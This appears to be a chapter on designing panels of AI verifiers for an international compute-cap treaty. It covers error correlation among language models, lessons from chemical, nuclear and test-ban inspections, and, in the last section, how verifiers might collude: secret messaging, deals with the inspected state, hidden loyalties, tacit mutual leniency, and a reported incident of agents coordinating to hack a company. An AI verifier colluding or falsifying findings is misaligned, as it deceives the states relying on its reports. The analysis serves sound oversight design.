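In general, a group needs at least 3*f* + 1 participants to cope with *f* liars, so it needs seven to cope with two. Suppose some method let six participants cope with two liars. Three generals could then use it by each playing the parts of two participants. One traitor among them would amount to two liars, so the method would solve the three-general problem, which is impossible. Lamport and colleagues also show that settling for approximate agreement does not lower this minimum.

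Their rule applies when participants cannot prove to one another what a third one said. Unforgeable signatures let them prove it. If C's verifier sends a signed report of "breach" to A's verifier and a signed report of "no breach" to B's, A's and B's verifiers can exchange the reports and see that C's signed both. Three participants are then enough to cope with one liar. The signed reports in the inspection above provide this protection.

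The states could instead send all the reports to a body they trust, such as a secretariat, which would give every state the same list. That works as long as the secretariat is honest, but the states would then depend on another single body. Signatures seem better because no state has to trust whoever collects the reports.

Neither method ensures that a report is true. Lamport and colleagues point out that a faulty input device may send meaningless values, and their algorithms only ensure that every processor uses the same values. A missile defence system therefore needs several radars as well as several computers. If B tampers with the only power meter, three honest verifiers will agree on the wrong number even if their signatures are perfect.

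### Chemical weapons samples go to two laboratories

Several treaties already have more than one body check the same facts. When inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) send samples away for analysis, the Chemical Weapons Convention requires at least two designated laboratories to test them.

*Sampling and Analysis*, a poster from the OPCW's laboratory, describes how inspectors divide a sample into eight portions. The inspected state gets one as a reference, the inspectors use two on site, and they set aside five in case they need outside laboratories. If the state disputes the result, it can have its own portion tested.

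According to a presentation by Atas, the OPCW gives samples new codes before distributing them, which makes it harder for a laboratory to know whose sample it has. The OPCW also doesn't say publicly which laboratories worked on a case, according to its *Designated Laboratories*. Both practices would be difficult to copy with a panel of AI verifiers. A data centre's logs might reveal whose they are even with the name removed, and if the same three verifiers examine every case, their involvement can't be kept secret.

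Laboratories have to keep proving their competence. The rules in OPCW (2024) require a laboratory to take a proficiency test at least once a year, with some exceptions, and to have three As, or two As and a B, on its last three tests. A laboratory that fails may lose its designation, temporarily or for good. The equivalent for AI verifiers would be a test on data centres where the testers already know whether a run broke the cap. Such tests would also measure the error rates assumed in the table above.

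The system worked after the sarin attack in Syria in August 2013. According to the fact sheet *Chemical Warfare Agents* (2026), two designated laboratories analysed tissue from a woman who had died, and both confirmed that sarin had poisoned her. One of them, a German military institute, later reported that it had shown this with five different methods. The finding therefore didn't depend on a single laboratory or technique.

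A second laboratory protects against a mistake by the first, but much less against an earlier one, because much else in the system is not duplicated. The same inspectors supervise the sampling, the same organisation transports the samples, and its chemists identify compounds with a common reference database. If someone tampered with a sample before the inspectors divided it, two excellent laboratories would both analyse the wrong material. The OPCW calls false positives one of the biggest challenges, because wrongly finding a banned chemical has far-reaching political consequences.

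### Nuclear inspectors gave up some duplication

The IAEA and Euratom, the European Atomic Energy Community, both inspect civilian nuclear material in the European Union. They used to inspect many sites together, either with Euratom's inspectors doing the work while the IAEA's watched or with both working as a team. *Safeguards in the European Union* (Thorstensen and Chitumbo, 1995) explains why the two bodies moved away from this.

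The main reason was waste. In 1990 the IAEA took more than 300 samples for analysis in these inspections, and Euratom probably took at least as many, when about half the total would have been enough. The two bodies were also developing separate video surveillance systems. Under a 1992 agreement, they adopted the principle of "one job, one person", shared laboratories and instruments, and added quality checks. At one German fuel plant, the IAEA's work fell from 450 person-days a year to 65. Across the states concerned, it fell from about 3,000 to 1,200, partly because two large facilities closed.

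Both bodies kept the right to reach their own conclusions. The IAEA's director general, Hans Blix, told its board that delegating the work to Euratom would be unacceptable and that the agency needed access to all necessary information. But an independent conclusion is worth less if it relies on the other body's measurement. If only one organisation's inspector weighs the fuel, the other organisation can question the result but has no second weighing to compare it with.

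A panel could save most of the same effort and still have some logs measured twice. Suppose the verifiers divide the logs among them and check a random 10 per cent twice, without knowing in advance which ones. If a verifier falsifies one log, there is only a 10 per cent chance that another will check it. If it falsifies twenty, the chance that another will check at least one of them is 88 per cent. Random double-checking can therefore catch repeated misconduct with little extra work, but it offers little protection if everything depends on one log.

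Argentina and Brazil have a different arrangement, which began as a way for the two rivals to reassure each other. In 1991 they created the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC). Inspectors from each country check the other's facilities. ABACC has about 50 inspectors from each country and makes more than 100 inspections a year at 76 sites, according to *Observer status for the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control*, by the two countries' ambassadors to the United Nations (Tropepi and Danese, 2025). The agency sends samples to laboratories in both countries, and an Argentine and a Brazilian jointly head each of its technical sections.

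The inspectors have a reason to look hard, since they are examining the neighbour's programme. An outsider might still worry that the two countries would cover for each other. The IAEA therefore inspects as well, and its agreement with the two countries requires it to make independent measurements to verify ABACC's findings. According to NTI, an American nuclear security non-profit, the IAEA would refer any violation it found to the UN Security Council.

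Here too, the inspectorates share a good deal. *30 years of ABACC*, a history by ABACC staff (Marzo, Maceiras and colleagues, 2021), lists around forty sets of common procedures for using equipment jointly, and the two agencies also agree in advance on what equipment to buy. In December 2025, ABACC trained six of its own inspectors and six from the IAEA together on procedures for Brazil's enrichment plants (ABACC, 2025). Marzo and colleagues see no conflict between such sharing and the duty to reach independent conclusions. That seems right for a camera that both agencies have examined. Common training is a little riskier, because inspectors who learn the same routine may also learn to overlook the same things.

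### Test-ban data go to every state

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO) collects data from more than 300 stations that monitor for explosions or sample the air for radioactive particles and gases. Computers at its centre in Vienna send out automatic lists of events one, four and six hours after they happen, and analysts issue a reviewed bulletin within two days. As CTBTO's *International Data Centre* explains, member states also have a right to all the raw data. Digital signatures show that nobody has altered the data on the way. Each state, rather than the organisation, decides whether an event was a nuclear test.

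This is the common feed from the inspection above, open to any number of readers. More than a hundred national data centres and tsunami warning centres are connected to the network. The treaty has 187 signatories, so many states probably still rely on the CTBTO's analysis or an ally's. In its report on 2025, the organisation describes a programme to enable every signatory to access and analyse the data (CTBTO, 2026). It also distributes a software package for national centres. A state that runs only this package can check whether the CTBTO applied its method correctly, but would need other software to find out whether the method was wrong.

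Open data don't guarantee agreement. Rombach and Wirth, in *Sprengstoff für die internationale Sicherheit*, treat the accusation that China has tested nuclear weapons in secret as unconfirmed. Such accusations are hard to settle partly because a small explosion in a large underground cavity sends less of its shock into the surrounding rock, so distant instruments record a weaker signal. Trevithick (2026), in *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally*, reports that the United States has simulated such a test with ordinary explosives to get better at detecting them. When the signal is faint, a hundred national centres may all interpret the same data differently. Resolving the disagreement then requires a site visit, which the organisation can't make until the treaty enters into force.

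For A, B and C, the equivalent would be a data centre whose power readings fit both 44 and 48 per cent. Adding verifiers that read the same meters would do little to settle which figure is right, so the test on B's chips would be much more useful.

### Who has inspected whom

Most arms control agreements between two states have not used a neutral body. In *Who Watches?*, Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues analysed an Uppsala University database of 99 verification mechanisms in agreements from 1959 to 2015. In bilateral agreements, the parties themselves did the checking in 58 of 61 mechanisms. In multilateral agreements, the parties did it in 53 per cent of mechanisms, a body the treaty created did it in 26 per cent, and an existing outside body did it in 21 per cent.

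The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty is a typical case of two states inspecting each other. Thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory in Votkinsk for thirteen years and watched what left the gate, while Soviet inspectors did the same in Utah. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, who describe this case in *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, suggest that multilateral agreements more often use institutions because hundreds of mutual inspections would be hard to coordinate and a neutral secretariat's findings are harder to dismiss as politically motivated.

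A panel on which A, B and C each provide a verifier would be closer to the bilateral tradition, with three parties instead of two. It might be easier to negotiate, since states have accepted such arrangements before, but it may be less suitable for serious accusations. Chennery and colleagues found that institutional bodies carried out 9 of the 13 challenge verifications, the kind that follow a specific suspicion, although such bodies account for only 21 per cent of all mechanisms. The sample is small, and the data cover how states arranged inspections but don't show whether the inspections caught anyone.

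Andersson Sundén and colleagues also note that states have tended not to request challenge inspections when the suspect has a powerful patron. They propose automatic triggers, so that an inspection doesn't depend on one government's willingness to accuse another. A rule that one verifier's alarm leads to a closer look would be such a trigger. C would not have to accuse B itself, which could matter if C depended on B for trade.

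### What duplication costs

Each additional verifier gives another machine access to B's secrets. If each has a 5 per cent chance a year of leaking them, three have a 14.3 per cent chance that at least one does, by the same arithmetic as the false alarms. B will probably be most worried about the verifier that A built. B could demand that the verifiers get less access, but this can make their checks less thorough. Some chemical companies allow inspectors to use their instruments only in a restricted mode that protects trade secrets, and the OPCW warns that this can prevent chemists from fully identifying what is in a sample.

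The states would also have to pay for several teams. According to Andersson Sundén and colleagues, inspectors at the IAEA and the OPCW earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers working on the most advanced AI may earn $500,000 to $3 million. Three separate verifiers would need three teams to build and maintain them, all hired from the same small pool. Using several verifiers would also burden the inspected party. Thorstensen and Chitumbo claim that one benefit of the shared Euratom arrangement is that plant operators face fewer conflicting demands from the two inspectorates.

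The political drawback may be the hardest to reduce. With the error rates used earlier, three honest verifiers fail to agree in about 14 per cent of clean cases and 27 per cent of breaches. B could then cite a verifier that cleared it, and A could cite one that didn't. Adding verifiers makes the majority more accurate but disagreement more common. With five, majority rule would miss only 0.9 per cent of breaches, but at least one verifier would dissent in 23 per cent of clean cases and 41 per cent of breaches.

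Keeping the reports secret, as the Chemical Weapons Convention does with inspection reports, would make dissents harder to exploit. But A and B would each have built one of the verifiers and would probably know what it had found, so a dissent could leak, and a selective leak might make the panel look as if it were hiding something. Publishing all three verdicts at once, along with the item on which they differ, would at least show other governments that the dispute was about, say, how much power a chip uses. The states could also agree beforehand that only the panel's combined finding permits a response under the agreement. A could still quote its own verifier in a speech, but could not use that verifier's report alone to justify abandoning the cap.

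## Errors that verifiers share

The panel's voting figures were based on the assumption that its three verifiers made mistakes independently. Verifiers that learned from similar data, or that read the same power meter, could easily go wrong on the same cases. A *shared error* is the same wrong finding made by two or more verifiers without coordinating. If all three verifiers overlook a breach in B's data centre, their reports match and nobody has a reason to check again.

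### What a second verifier adds

*Error correlation*, written ρ, is a number for how far two verifiers tend to be wrong on the same cases. It is 0 if their mistakes overlap no more than chance would produce, and 1 if they are wrong on exactly the same cases. Suppose one verifier misses a share *p*₁ of breaches and the other misses a share *p*₂. Both miss the same breach with probability

*p*₁*p*₂ + ρ · √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)) · √(*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)).

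The product *p*₁*p*₂ is the share of breaches that both verifiers would miss if their errors were independent, and the remaining term is what correlation adds. If each verifier misses 10 per cent of breaches, both miss 1 per cent plus ρ times 9 per cent, which is 1 per cent when ρ is 0 and 3.3 per cent when ρ is 0.26. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) applies this formula to pairs of AI models that judge the same claims, and one of its average values of ρ for models from different developers is 0.26.

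False alarms follow the same formula. With the error rates used earlier, an alarm from both verifiers is right 97 per cent of the time if their errors are independent, but only 86 per cent of the time if ρ is 0.26 for both kinds of error. A clean report from both is also less reliable, since about one such case in 250 would be a breach, instead of one in 800.

If every pair among *n* verifiers has the same correlation ρ, the group carries about as much information as *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) independent verifiers. The formula comes from survey research, where nine people from one household give a pollster less information than nine strangers do.

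| ρ | Breaches that two verifiers both miss | Three verifiers are worth | Nine verifiers are worth | Most that any number could be worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 3 | 9 | no limit |
| 0.10 | 1.9% | 2.5 | 5.0 | 10 |
| 0.26 | 3.3% | 2.0 | 2.9 | 3.8 |
| 0.44 | 5.0% | 1.6 | 2.0 | 2.3 |
| 1 | 10.0% | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The correlation between pairs of verifiers doesn't determine how often all three miss a breach, because the third may or may not miss the same breaches as the other two. Under the beta-binomial, a common statistical model, all three would miss 1.6 per cent of breaches at a ρ of 0.26, compared with 0.1 per cent if their errors were independent. A majority would miss 6.9 per cent, compared with 2.8 per cent. That is still better than the 10 per cent that a lone verifier misses, but it leaves the states little room for other failures if they have to catch nine breaches in ten.

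### Separate programmers made the same mistakes

Software engineers faced this problem long before AI verifiers existed. In *N-version programming*, several teams write the same program separately, the versions run at once, and the system uses the majority output. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether such versions fail independently. They had 27 students at two universities each write, without communicating, a program that decides whether to launch a missile interceptor, and ran every version on a million random test cases. The programs were individually very reliable, but two or more failed on the same case far more often than independence would predict.

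In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI coding agents. They gave the original specification to 69 combinations of coding agent, underlying model and programming language. Forty-eight of the resulting programs passed 200 screening tests and were then run on a million random cases. At least two programs failed together on 429 cases, compared with about 115 expected if the programs failed independently. Ron and colleagues then formed all 17,296 possible trios and let each decide by majority vote. The average number of failures per million cases fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a trio.

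Voting removed two thirds of the failures even though the programs weren't independent, because the failures were unevenly distributed. One very bad program failed 10,469 times, which accounts for 218 of the average of 387 failures. In a trio, the other two programs almost always outvote it.

Most of the remaining failures came from one mistake. The programs had to check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many computed the circle that passes through all three points, but a smaller circle may contain them. Eighteen programs failed between 100 and 1,000 times each, many on exactly the same cases. A random trio has a 31.3 per cent chance of including at least two of those eighteen, and 31.5 per cent of trios failed at least once. The close match suggests trios failed almost entirely because two members had made the circle mistake.

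When that happened, voting didn't help at all. The trios that failed did so about 416 times each on average, roughly as often as a single program with the mistake. In some of them, two faulty programs outvoted a perfect one. Similarly, a panel of A, B and C would reliably correct a misreading by only one verifier but confirm a misreading that two of them shared. The states would be right to use a vote, but they couldn't work out how safe they were by multiplying the three miss rates together.

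A larger study, *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026), found a smaller benefit. Twelve models wrote programs for 224 contest problems. A single program that had passed a basic screen solved 88 per cent of problems completely on average, and a vote among five programs solved 91 per cent. This gain was 44 per cent of what would have been possible if the programs had failed independently. When all five programs came from one model, the figure was only 24 per cent.

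### Hard cases are often hard for everyone

Programs can fail on the same inputs even if their authors share nothing but the task. *Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement* (Almeida, Gashi and colleagues, 2026) recounts the researchers Eckhardt and Lee's explanation that separate teams tend to find the same cases difficult.

Suppose one breach in ten is well disguised, and each of two verifiers misses 55 per cent of the disguised breaches and 5 per cent of the others, or 10 per cent overall. Suppose also that their mistakes are independent within each group. About 30 per cent of the disguised breaches (0.55 × 0.55) and 0.25 per cent of the others will then get past both verifiers, or about 3.3 per cent of all breaches. A ρ of about 0.25 would give the same result, even though the verifiers need not share any code or training data.

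Later work by Littlewood and Miller, which Almeida and colleagues also describe, allows each team to use a different method, so the teams may find different cases hard. Suppose that A's verifier relies on power readings and misses 55 per cent of one kind of breach, while C's relies on network traffic and misses 55 per cent of another kind. Each kind makes up a tenth of all breaches, and each verifier misses 5 per cent of everything else. Each verifier still misses 10 per cent of breaches overall, but both miss only 0.75 per cent, compared with 1 per cent if their errors were independent.

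The methods have to differ substantially, though. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) concluded that minor differences in how teams develop their software would do little to reduce the faults behind correlated failures. Three laboratories that train similar models and give them the same logs would probably resemble three student teams more than they would a power meter and a network tap.

### Nine judges with about two votes

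Researchers often use language models to judge the work of other models. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) found that nine such judges were worth only about two independent ones. The nine models, from seven developers, each read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether one sentence followed from the other, contradicted it, or did neither. Kohli counted the majority answer of 100 human readers as correct. The average correlation between the judges' errors was 0.39, which makes the nine worth 2.2 independent judges. The often-repeated figure of 0.44 comes from an additional test, in which the same judges chose the better of two answers, and makes them worth 2.0.

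All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 sentence pairs. If their errors were independent, the expected number would be less than one. When the judges were unanimous, they were right 91 per cent of the time, compared with more than 99.9 per cent expected under independence. The majority was right on 72.0 per cent of all pairs and the best single judge on 71.8 per cent. More complex ways of weighting the votes hardly helped, and asking the models to reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.46.

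Some of the "errors" on the sentence pairs may be disagreements with human opinion, which probably inflates the correlation somewhat. If nine models read an ambiguous sentence in the same defensible way and most people read it differently, all nine count as wrong. But the correlation was higher when models chose between two answers, where the correct options were fixed. Kohli also estimates that human panels have about twice as many effective votes, though that comparison is less convincing because the human answers also determined what counted as correct.

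A panel with few effective votes can still be useful. *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 configurations of language models to check labels for online shopping, and the panel outperformed each of its members even though it had only about 2.6 effective votes. In *Blind to the Pivotal Vote* (2026), seven models scored proposed solutions, and a separate verification signal then replaced one of the models. The number of effective votes didn't measurably change, but the panel became more accurate, and all of the improvement came in close votes. A physical test on B's chips could help in the same way when the verifiers are split two to one.

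Rival states may also care less than a company choosing software about whether a panel of verifiers beats its best member. They may not know which verifier is best, and a state would be reluctant to rely on that verifier alone if its rival had built it.

Relying on average correlation can also lead to underestimates of how often all the verifiers fail together. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) tested 15 leading models on the same 480 questions, and all 15 were wrong on 3.3 per cent of them. A standard statistical model based on their average correlation of 0.46 predicted 0.11 per cent. The gap persisted when the pool had only one model from each developer. The paper compares this with the models that banks once used for bundles of loans, which also underestimated how often many loans would default at once. Even with an accurate measurement of ρ between pairs of verifiers,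 the states could still badly misjudge how often the whole panel would fail.

### Do better models make more similar mistakes?

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined this on a much larger scale, using the answers of 349 models to about 12,000 multiple-choice questions on one public leaderboard and of 71 models to about 14,000 questions on another. On the leaderboard with 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, against 33 per cent if they had picked at random. On the one with 349 models, the figures were 42 and 13 per cent. Models from the same company, or with the same underlying design, shared wrong answers more often. So did pairs of accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

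Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern in 130 models in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*. They sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. Their measure adjusts for accurate models often agreeing simply because both are right. The more capable the models were, the more alike their mistakes were. The difficulty of the questions explained little of this similarity, and using a different type of neural network didn't seem to reduce it much.

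Leading judges tend to share more errors with each other than with weaker judges. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.42 between leading judges from different providers, about the same as the 0.40 between judges within Google's Gemini family. The correlation was only 0.07 between leading judges and judges whose weights anyone can download.

This suggests that a mediocre second verifier could be more useful than another excellent one. Suppose A's verifier misses 10 per cent of breaches. If its partner also misses 10 per cent and ρ is 0.42, 4.8 per cent of breaches get past both. If the partner misses 30 per cent but ρ is 0.07, 4.0 per cent do. The weaker partner would still be a poor replacement for A's verifier, and it loses its advantage as a second verifier if it misses 40 per cent.

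The evidence is mixed on whether more capable models share more errors. In their programming tests, Nogueira and colleagues found that stronger models had more distinctive failures than weaker ones. Multiple-choice questions may partly explain the difference between studies, because they offer only a few tempting wrong answers, while a program can fail in many ways. The twelve models were also mostly small or mid-range. It is therefore uncertain whether future verifiers will become more alike as they improve, though all three studies found much more overlap than would occur if models failed independently.

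Estimating a quantity is closer to what a panel would do with B's power readings. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) had 15 small models make rough numerical estimates. Their errors correlated at about 0.64 to 0.67, after the researchers limited the influence of extreme values, and tended to go in the same direction. Averaging helps when some estimates are too high and others too low, but if all three verifiers overestimate how much power a chip needs, the average of their figures will make B's training run look smaller than it was.

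### Choosing verifiers that differ

An obvious remedy is to require verifiers from different model families. Gorbett and colleagues tested this with 15 public-weight models from five families, using five sets of true and false claims. They measured *false agreement*, the share of false claims that both models in a pair accept. They mostly used probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity instead of its answer.

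With one type of probe, the average correlation was 0.36 within families and 0.26 across them, but false agreement differed little, at 9.8 per cent and 8.9 per cent. With another type of probe, the correlation was also lower across families, but false agreement was slightly higher, at 8.9 per cent compared with 8.4 per cent within families.

The probes were wrong on roughly 17 to 21 per cent of false claims. By the formula, two verifiers that each accept 21 per cent of false claims will both accept 4.4 per cent of them by chance, whatever families they come from. Lower correlation reduces only the overlap above that level. Some of the models that appeared only in mixed pairs were also less accurate than average, which cancelled part of the benefit of mixing families.

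If two verifiers each miss 10 per cent of breaches, reducing the correlation between their misses (ρ) from 0.36 to 0.26 would cut the share of breaches that both miss from 4.2 to 3.3 per cent. Reducing each verifier's miss rate to 8 per cent, with ρ still at 0.36, would have the same effect. States might find it easier to make two similar verifiers slightly better than to find two that are truly different. Gorbett and colleagues recommend measuring accuracy and overlap directly, since false agreement varied far more between individual pairs, from 0.5 to 29 per cent, than between families.

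A test from September 2026 could help with choosing verifiers. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) collected repeated answers from 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts. They ran pairs of answers through a compression program, which saves more space when two texts share patterns. They then subtracted what the texts' length and characters alone would explain, which left a score for how differently two models build their answers.

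Pairs that scored as more different were less likely to choose the same wrong answer on ten unrelated benchmarks. Under majority vote, groups of five models chosen by this score gave 11.4 wrong answers and 72.4 correct ones per 100 questions, against 12.7 and 71.6 for equally capable groups chosen at random. The gain is small, but the method needs no answer key and no access to the models' weights, so A could use it on B's verifier without learning B's secrets. A builder that knew about the test might be able to pass it by changing its verifier's writing style. Tieman and Markou didn't examine this possibility.

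### Common ancestors and ambiguous rules

Tieman and Markou suspect that models have become similar because their training data, designs and training methods have converged, and possibly because developers train models on one another's outputs, a practice called *distillation*. If C trains its verifier on answers from A's verifier, C's verifier may learn the mistakes of A's along with its skills.

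It can be hard for outsiders to tell whether two models share an origin. Kim and colleagues found two models, one from Google and one from the company Writer, that gave the same answer on 99.87 per cent of the questions that both got wrong. They knew of no public statement that the models were related. States that wanted separate verifiers would therefore need records of what each builder started from and whose outputs it trained on. They would also need to test how often the finished systems make the same mistakes.

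A verifier may also be too lenient if it resembles the inspected party's own AI. Goel and colleagues had nine models grade the answers of 39 others without an answer key. The graders gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after accounting for accuracy. If B used an AI model to write explanations for its missing logs, a verifier derived from a similar model might overrate their credibility.

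Ambiguous rules are another common cause. Ron and colleagues traced some shared failures to the specification, which allowed two mathematically equivalent ways of computing an angle. These gave different results in very close cases because of how the program compared numbers. All the coding agents had also received 15 worked examples, which evidently didn't resolve the ambiguity. *Experiments in fault tolerant software reliability* tested 20 programs for one task and found seven faults that appeared in more than one program. The only two that were difficult to find came from ambiguities in the specification.

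Shared errors are likely to be a worse problem with treaty text than with programming. Suppose the agreement caps the computation "used to train a model" at 4 × 10²⁵ operations. B spends 3 × 10²⁵ on a training run and another 2 × 10²⁵ on having an older model write the training data, so B exceeds the cap only if writing the data counts. All three verifiers may read the phrase narrowly and clear B, which may outrage A. Unlike a programmer, A has no reference answer to check against, because the negotiators may never have decided what the phrase covered.

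Translating the rule into a formal language that a computer can check would force some of these decisions. *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026) had AI models translate programming tasks into formal rules, either twice in one language or once in each of two contrasting languages. When both translations were wrong, they had the same wrong meaning 10.1 per cent of the time with one language and 5.7 per cent with two. On another benchmark the figure fell only from 25.2 to 21.9 per cent. Negotiators could compare two such translations to find clauses that need rewriting. The comparison would miss clauses that both translations got wrong in the same way, so for those negotiators would have to work through difficult cases themselves and write down the answers before any verifier saw them.

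### Several intelligence services relied on one source in Iraq

The intelligence on Iraq before the 2003 invasion is a well-known example of shared evidence. In October 2002, American agencies judged with high confidence that Iraq had biological weapons and described mobile plants for producing them. Nearly all the evidence for these plants came from an Iraqi engineer in Germany, code-named Curveball. German intelligence questioned him and passed on reports, and the American Defense Intelligence Agency circulated almost a hundred of them. British assessments also drew on him. American intelligence officers did not question him themselves until 2004.

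In February 2003, US Secretary of State Colin Powell told the UN Security Council about the mobile plants and cited four sources. The presidential commission led by Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb concluded in 2005 that the case had rested almost entirely on Curveball. The Defense Intelligence Agency had already identified one of the other sources, a defector, as a fabricator, but the warning hadn't reached the people preparing the speech. In 2011, Curveball told the Guardian that he had made the story up.

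UN inspectors had returned to Iraq in November 2002 and carried out about 700 inspections before leaving in March 2003. They looked for the mobile plants and found none. The IAEA reported finding no sign of a revived nuclear weapons programme, and said that documents about an Iraqi purchase of uranium from Niger were not authentic. The inspectors did not declare Iraq free of banned weapons. Hans Blix, who led the UN team, said that questions about old stocks remained open and his team needed months more. After the invasion, the American-led Iraq Survey Group found neither stockpiles of banned weapons nor mobile plants.

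The inspectors did better largely because they gathered their own evidence. They could enter buildings, take samples and ask for documents, while the intelligence services mostly reinterpreted reports from elsewhere. The services also all started by assuming that Iraq was hiding weapons, because it had done so before, and this made weak evidence look stronger.

Separate analysts can sometimes correct one another even when they have the same evidence. Experts at the US Department of Energy studied the aluminium tubes that the CIA believed were for enriching uranium and thought them poorly suited to it. The experts could check the CIA's reasoning because the tubes were physical objects with known dimensions, whereas analysts could check much less of Curveball's story from a distance.

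On-site inspection doesn't guarantee detection either. Throughout the 1980s, IAEA inspectors had good evidence about the declared nuclear sites they visited in Iraq. They had very little evidence about the rest of the country, and they missed a secret weapons programme that came to light only after the 1991 war.

The number of verifiers on a panel that report a breach matters less than where their evidence came from. Each report could list the instruments used for each finding, so that A, B and C could count the separate sources before deciding how much to trust a unanimous verdict.

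### From benchmarks to data centres

The studies of language models are strong evidence against assuming that verifiers from different companies will make independent mistakes, but the states can't use them to work out what ρ would be in an inspection. Average correlations in these studies ranged from 0.07 to 0.67, depending on the models and the task. If two verifiers each missed 10 per cent of breaches, correlations in that range would mean that between 1.6 and 7.0 per cent of breaches were missed by both.

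Verifiers in an inspection might share fewer errors than models on a benchmark do, or more. Benchmarks usually give every model the same text, whereas verifiers could have separate instruments, which should reduce the overlap. States would also build specialised systems, probably from newer models than most of those in the studies. But a party that wants to cheat will look for blind spots common to all the verifiers, whereas benchmark questions don't change in response to the models' weaknesses. A low average correlation between the verifiers' errors on ordinary cases would therefore give little assurance that any of them would catch the cheating.

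Benchmarks also have answer keys, which the states would usually lack. Gorbett and colleagues describe a check that needs no key. The states would ask each verifier, in separate questions, whether a run stayed within the cap and whether it exceeded the cap. Exactly one of these is true, so if two verifiers say yes to both questions, they have accepted the same false claim. In the experiments, which adjusted the models' written answers for a tendency to say yes, this check exposed 30 to 78 per cent of false agreements, depending on the dataset. It can't expose the error when both verifiers say that a run over the cap stayed within it and did not exceed it, because those answers are consistent.

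To find errors that verifiers share, the states would need proficiency tests like those for chemical weapons laboratories, using many breaches they had staged themselves. In a test with 100 staged breaches, two verifiers that each miss 10 per cent would be expected to both miss the same breach once if their misses were independent, and about three times if the correlation between their misses (ρ) were 0.26. Chance could easily produce that difference. With 500 breaches, the expected numbers would be 5 and 17, which is a much clearer difference. Staging 500 convincing breaches would probably require simulated data centres, and the states would have to repeat at least part of the exercise whenever a builder substantially updated its verifier.

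## Collusion between verifiers

Verifiers *collude* when they coordinate, by communicating or by predicting one another, to report something other than what they found. Suppose B's chips ran at 48 per cent of their full rate, which exceeds the cap. A's and C's verifiers collude if both find 48 per cent but report 44, each counting on the other to do the same. If both instead misread the power meters and arrive at 44, they have made the same error without colluding.

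A shared error and collusion would give the states the same two reports but require different remedies. A better power meter might correct the error, but it wouldn't stop collusion, because colluding verifiers already have the right figure. Keeping the verifiers apart might prevent collusion without correcting their shared mistakes. To find out which problem they had, the states could give one verifier an old case again, with no sign that any other verifier would report on it. An honest mistake should recur, whereas a verifier that lied only because it expected support might now report the correct figure, 48. The test works only if the verifier can't tell it from a real inspection.

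### Three kinds of collusion

A's and B's verifiers might collude by exchanging messages and agreeing that each will clear the other side's data centres. Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes a real incident in which a group of OpenAI's agents secretly coordinated to hack another company.

A verifier might also collude with the inspected party. B could offer C a trade deal if C's verifier overlooks eleven days of missing logs. Under majority rule, B would need two verifiers on its side to avoid a formal finding, but one of them could be its own. (A verifier that favours B because its builder made it that way has a hidden loyalty, and needs no accomplice.)

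Finally, verifiers might coordinate without communicating, which would leave the states no messages to intercept. Two petrol stations on the same road can keep prices high if each matches the other's price. Similarly, verifiers that test one another might all work out that harsh reports lead to harsh reports in return, and so go easy on each other.

### Drexler's six conditions

Many researchers have assumed that several superintelligent systems would inevitably collude and in effect act as one. Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) argues that people can readily prevent this.

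His argument begins with the point that collusion depends on circumstances, and that designers control many of these. He names six.

| Circumstance | Collusion is harder if | On the panel of A, B and C |
|---|---|---|
| Number of systems | There are many | There are three |
| Effect of one defector | A single defector ruins the plot | True if one alarm triggers a closer look; under majority rule, two verifiers can block a finding |
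| Similarity | They have different histories and opposed aims | Rivals build them, but probably from similar data |
| Communication | Information flows through a few controlled channels | Sealed reports help; comparing reports afterwards opens a channel |
| Repetition | Each decision is a single move that others can hardly observe | The same verifiers meet at every inspection |
| Shared knowledge | They don't all know the strategic situation | The treaty and the panel's rules are probably public |

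Drexler adds that engineers would want most of these safeguards anyway. To get good answers, they would ask several different systems and use others as critics, any one of which could expose a deceptive answer. He concludes that people could get trustworthy answers from a set of systems that they don't trust individually. He is claiming that some such arrangement works, so one that fails doesn't refute him, but A, B and C still need to know whether theirs works.

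By these standards, the panel is only moderately protected. Its biggest weakness is probably that the same verifiers meet repeatedly. A verifier that goes easy on another today can expect a favour in return only if they meet again and at least one of them knows what happened last time. The states could start a fresh copy of each verifier for every inspection and keep the record of past inspections themselves. But a verifier with no memory wouldn't notice that B had explained its missing logs differently last year, so human inspectors or separate software would have to make that comparison.

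Adding verifiers makes collusion harder only if the collusion needs nearly all of them. When Drexler presented his argument to other AI safety researchers in 2022, one objected that dictators purge their inner circles to keep them small, because a larger circle makes it easier to assemble enough people for a coup. But a coup doesn't need everyone in the circle. On a panel of nine verifiers, five could block a finding under majority rule, but all nine would have to stay silent if one alarm were enough to start a closer look.

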